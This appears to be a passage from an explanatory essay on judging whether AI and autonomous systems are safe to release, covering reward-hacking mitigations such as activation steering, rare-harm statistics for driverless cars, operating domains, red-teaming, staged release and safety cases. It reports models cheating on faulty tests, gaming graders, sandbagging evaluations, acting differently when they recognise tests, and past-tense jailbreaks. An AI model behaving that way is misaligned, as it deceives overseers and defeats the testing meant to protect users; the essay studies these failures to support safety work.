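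Forbidding the specific exploit in each setting reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding ones. Developers usually can't write such an instruction, though, because they would need to know the exploit in advance.

General principles may also reduce cheating. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated 27% of the time. Adding a written list of principles against cheating reduced this to 2%. The researchers expect instructions to become less effective over long tasks, when the model has to condense or discard earlier text.

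They therefore also changed the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers compared these lists when the model was about to cheat and when it declined to, and so found a direction, *v*, associated with cheating. The quantity *p* = *v* · *h* measures how far the model's current state points in that direction. One method leaves the state alone unless *p* exceeds a threshold τ, in which case it replaces *h* with

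*h* − (*p* − τ)*v*.

If the threshold is 2 and *p* reaches 5, the method subtracts three units of *v* to bring *p* back to 2. This reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly harming performance on ordinary problems. Another version added a direction found by optimisation at every step of the model's reasoning. It eliminated cheating in the test and raised success on ordinary problems from 75% to 82%.

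These are impressive results for a method that needs so little compute, and directions found in coding tasks also reduced gaming in written tasks after some adjustment. But the experiments used one fairly small model and mainly one set of tasks, and another language model judged which actions counted as cheating. Steering also requires access to a model's internal state, which customers of most leading models don't have.

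Better tests don't always narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many connected requirements at once. Extra tests help only when the agent has the necessary skill but had no reason to use it.

Developers can also train a model not to game. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may teach a reward-seeker only that graders dislike a certain trick in a certain setting, and leave it just as attentive to graders everywhere else. OpenAI could test for this by applying their method to Astra before and after alignment training. After training, a model that had only learned which tricks to avoid would still follow the grader's supposed preferences when they conflicted with its users', while one whose aim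 had changed would not.

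## What a safety judgement can rest on

A developer who knows how often a model games its tasks still has to decide whether to release it. The makers of a taxi, a robot or a video feed face the same decision. The usual argument for release has five premises.

1. The system did well in tests.
2. The tests resemble the conditions of use.
3. The score measures what matters.
4. The system doesn't change the conditions it works in.
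5. There were enough trials to reveal rare harms.

The conclusion is that the system is safe. Any of the premises can be false while the other four are true.

Ordinary testing usually exposes a capability failure, which contradicts the claim that the system did well. But a result depends on how the testers ran the test. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the measured safety of language models can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. The claim that a system did well is reasonable when the testers used the same setup as the eventual users and somebody else has repeated the result.

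Learned shortcuts and goal misgeneralisation cause harm when test conditions differ from conditions of use. The robot that picked bottles by colour did well on every test with rubbish from its own plant. A buyer can reasonably assume that the conditions are similar if the test items are a recent random sample from the place where the system will work. The error bound of Ben-David and colleagues can't replace such a sample, because one of its terms depends on the right answers in the new conditions.

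Specification gaming raises a system's score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The score is most trustworthy when evaluators check success without relying on the signal that trained the system. This is easy with bottles, because engineers can look in the bin instead of reading the counter, but harder with videos, because a survey of users is another proxy.

A system that changes its own situation makes earlier tests of it out of date. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a small boost to one kind of clip changed people's viewing for weeks. Assuming stable conditions is safer for a program that labels old photographs, because its answers don't affect which photograph comes next.

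The last premise fails when a hazard is so rare that the trials never include it. A few hundred trials may be enough to reveal a common harm, but it takes far more to reveal a risk of road deaths.

### How many trials a rare harm requires

Suppose a system causes a certain harm with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 harmless trials, the limit is about 1 in 1,000, which means that a system with a higher rate of harm would have had less than a 5% chance of causing none in those trials.

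*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower rate, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

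The table gives the distances for deaths and for two more common events, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets. The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better and that the company has an 80% chance of showing it.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
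| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, suggested in a mailing-list reply that crashes might be the more practical measure, noting that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal (Bishop 2016, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*). This is sensible, but it makes crashes a proxy for deaths. If a fleet had half as many crashes as human drivers, but each crash was four times as likely to be fatal, it would cause twice as many deaths.

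Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not collect enough evidence about deaths before release. Waymo has since collected evidence after release, with 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in the table, but the mileage alone doesn't show that Waymo's death rate is as low as the human rate. The calculation requires a record without deaths, and the human rate covers freeways and every type of vehicle, including motorcycles, which have about 20 times the overall death rate.

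The trials also have to be independent. Suppose taxis stop correctly for school buses 3,000 times, but at only 30 bus stops, and the software handles each stop either always correctly or always wrongly. The company then has 30 independent trials, not 3,000. The taxis could be failing at up to about 10% of all stops, whereas counting every encounter as an independent trial would put the limit at 0.1% of encounters.

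### When conditions or software change

A rate measured over many miles is an average over the conditions the cars drove in. If only 0.1% of 275 million death-free miles were in snow, the company has 275,000 snowy miles, and the upper limit on the death rate in snow is about 1,090 per 100 million miles. In a city where a fifth of driving is in snow, the record would be compatible with more than 200 deaths per 100 million miles overall. The taxis might be safe in snow, but the record contains almost no evidence about it.

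Changing the software has a similar effect. The update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall changed how the taxis behaved, so their earlier encounters with buses were no longer good evidence of how the taxis would behave. Strictly, *n* should go back to zero after every update. That seems excessive when an update only changes the colour of a passenger's screen, but somebody has to judge which updates are harmless, and the school-bus fault came from a change to a different part of the software.

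In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for a middle way between reusing old evidence in full and discarding it. In their example, a car with fixed software moves from winter to summer driving in one city. An assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

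Many sets of prior beliefs fit those judgements, and the method reports the lowest confidence any of them gives that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, this confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises it to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

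The example is favourable because the car moves to easier conditions. For a move from summer to winter, an assessor would have no good reason to be 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work, which is unfortunate because developers update their systems often.

### Models with too many uses to test

The makers of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will ask it to do, whereas a taxi company can at least list the roads its cars will use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how such models perform in pre-release tests and what they do afterwards.

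Many tests don't measure the ability they claim to. A model can often get a multiple-choice question right by using a shortcut. Even a sound score is a poor guide to how a model will behave with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Testers also can't foresee every way people will use a model. Putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training.

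The gap matters more because so many products are built on a few models. A fault in one model can appear in healthcare, finance and education at the same time, and no single tester knows all the settings where that model is used.

Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. In experiments, some models have deliberately underperformed in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 3/*n* limit applies only to its behaviour in recognisable tests, so running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Developers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use. Neither step gives a guarantee, since a model might notice differences its testers missed.

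### Restricting where a system may operate

When a system's tests don't match its use, the most direct remedy is to forbid untested uses. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate. The term comes from driving automation, where it is part of the standard classification, SAE J3016. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adapts it to farm machinery.

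In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft required manufacturers to describe the system's operating domain by its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A company that keeps its taxis on dry city streets doesn't need evidence about snow or freeways, so the restriction makes its argument for safety easier to support.

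A domain is usually a list of permitted conditions, but a failure rate depends on how often each one occurs. Winter and summer driving could both fall within the same domain and have very different failure rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore treat the domain as a probability distribution over scenarios, which is a better basis for a claim about risk but requires much more data.

The list is also limited to features that somebody thought of. The engineers at the recycling plant might have specified the lighting, the belt speed and the types of bottle, but they would probably not have thought to rule out a yellow frame around the waste chute.

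Conditions can also change while the system is working, as when a permitted road floods or police close a lane. An EU legal text on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, describes an automated driving system as one that can manage "all driving situations reasonably expected" within its domain. A lawyer and an engineer could disagree about whether that includes a flood on a 40 mph road. For a chatbot, it is hard even to start listing the situations to expect. A company can restrict it to questions about insurance, but customers will still mention their illnesses and divorces.

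### Staging the difficult cases

Stress tests can show the same level of safety with far fewer trials. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 taxi trips. A developer stages 1,000 encounters with it and the taxi handles them all, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% per encounter. Multiplying that by the hazard's frequency gives at most 3 failures per 100 million trips. To show the same thing by ordinary driving, the company would need 100 million trips without a failure.

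The saving depends on knowing how common the hazard is and on staging it realistically. A cardboard child in front of a parked car may look quite different on camera from a real child. The calculation also covers only that one hazard, so it provides no evidence about hazards that aren't on the developer's list.

Stress tests have already revealed a good deal about robot policies, including that some robot arms reached for objects where they used to be. But Fei and colleagues found that two changes made together lowered performance more than their separate effects would predict, and the number of tests grows quickly when changes are combined. With seven kinds of change at five strengths each, there are 35 single tests but 525 ways to combine two different kinds.

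For language models, the nearest equivalent is *red-teaming*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that the results depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what tools the model can use, so finding nothing isn't good evidence that the risk is low. Any misbehaviour the team does find is much firmer evidence of risk.

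### Noticing unfamiliar inputs and stopping

A system could also check each input as it arrives and stop, or ask for help, when the input looks unlike its training data. One way is to score each input for unfamiliarity and set a threshold. This would catch some hazards that nobody listed.

Because unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and stops the taxi unnecessarily about 10,000 times, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous scenes.

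A detector can also miss the change that matters, because how unusual a picture looks is only a rough guide to whether the system's rule still gives the right answer. When a recycler stops accepting black trays, the trays look the same as before. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of a level had the same pixels as a coin at the end. Conversely, a new building's wallpaper might trigger constant alarms even though the robot could work there without trouble.

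The system then has to respond sensibly. The Waymo taxi that detected a flooded road did not. Stopping is a good default for a robot arm beside a conveyor belt but a poor one for a car in the fast lane. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, requires cars that share driving with a person to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if that person fails to take over, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The manoeuvre can include changing lanes. The developer has to test this manoeuvre too, and the car will have to perform it when conditions are already unusual.

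Asking a person for help gives that person part of the problem. They can see things that a model misses, but they may have a poor view and only a few seconds to answer.

### Releasing in stages

Kalra and Paddock thought pilot studies might be an essential step before wide use, because no amount of test driving could remove the uncertainty. The 3/*n* rule gives a rough idea of how quickly such a study can safely grow. After 100,000 trips without harm, the upper limit is 3 harms per 100,000 trips. At that rate, the next 10,000 trips would cause 0.3 harms on average, whereas 10 million trips would cause 300. Expanding gradually therefore puts fewer people at risk while the company learns how safe its system is.

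The pilot is still an experiment on its participants and on the pedestrians around them, who never agreed to take part. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They also wanted rules that regulators would revise at planned intervals as evidence came in.

Staged release depends on monitoring, which is often missing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. The new UN driving rules require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously, report on it and store safety data.

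Even good monitoring misses harms that nobody measures, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A pilot can also end before harms appear, since a feed, for example, may change people's habits over months.

Staged release works best when the developer can withdraw the system, as Waymo can with its taxis. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. In October 2026, a proposed amendment to the UN rules called for an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

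### Writing the argument down

A *safety case* brings these kinds of evidence together in a written argument. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, is built around one. The latest edition, the third, added autonomous trucks in 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

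For stopped school buses, the top claim might be that the taxi won't pass one illegally. The narrower claims under it would be that the cameras detect the stop arm at dusk, that the software doesn't treat a waiting taxi as an obstruction, and that remote assistants answer questions about buses correctly. Each needs its own evidence. A reader who doubts the argument can point to the claim that lacks support, which is impossible with a single crash rate.

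A long argument can look stronger than it is. If it depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A developer also cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete. UL Standards & Engagement describes the requirements in its standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to identify additional hazards.

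ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals more directly with systems that fail although nothing has broken. It covers hazards that arise because a function was inadequately specified or performed inadequately. A misread closure sign on a freeway ramp would be an example. The standard also has sections on recommending release and on observing the vehicle in operation. A revision was at an early draft stage in July 2026. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient on its own for highly automated driving and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

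The UN rules also rely mainly on the safety case. They include general requirements, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. This has some merit, because a fixed test would be vulnerable to Goodhart's law. But without a threshold, two regulators could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions.

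The quality of the argument also depends on who checks it. Developers have a commercial interest in release, which conflicts with evaluating their own systems impartially. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that they therefore can't ensure safety through self-evaluation, but that is too sweeping, since Waymo's own monitoring found its first known school-bus case. The draft UN rules called for independent audits and allowed regulators to ask for more tests. General-purpose models get less outside checking. Some of their developers refer to safety cases in their policies, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

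### When competence makes a failure worse

A safety judgement depends on both how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Suppose two robots have learned to head for yellow frames, and both are put to work in a plant where a yellow frame surrounds the waste chute. The clumsy one drops most of its bottles on the floor, where workers notice them within minutes. The skilled one puts 10,000 bottles a day down the chute, and because the belt stays clear and nothing breaks, nobody may notice until the recycler's monthly figures come in.

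Skill also lets a system complete plans that a clumsy one would almost never finish. If a harmful outcome requires 20 consecutive steps, a system that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82% of attempts. A skilled system can also get around obstacles that people put there to stop it, or hide what it has done, as the model that deliberately submitted a worse solution did.

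Incompetence is more dangerous than competence when a single mistake can cause the harm. A self-driving taxi that fails to brake can kill somebody even if its goal is right, and greater skill would make it safer. Competence increases the danger mainly when the harm takes sustained effort, or when visible mistakes would have warned people in time.

Some people conclude that narrow systems are safer. A robot that only moves bottles can misplace them and perhaps hurt someone standing near its arm, whereas a general-purpose model with access to email, software and payments could pursue a wrong aim in ways nobody had considered. Testers can also cover a much larger share of the situations a narrow system will encounter. Goldilocks' law, under which some proxy is beneficial if the agent is weak enough, gives this view some mathematical support.

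This argument is good when the limits apply to what the system can affect, but a system that does only one task can still have large effects. A video feed that only ranks videos may do so for hundreds of millions of people a day, and a taxi weighs more than a tonne and shares its software with thousands of others. A narrow system may also lack the knowledge to recognise that something has gone wrong. A broader one might work out that plastic at a recycling plant shouldn't go in the waste, though it might not act on that. For the two robots at the chute, limiting how far the arm can swing would help more than limiting how many tasks the robots have learned.
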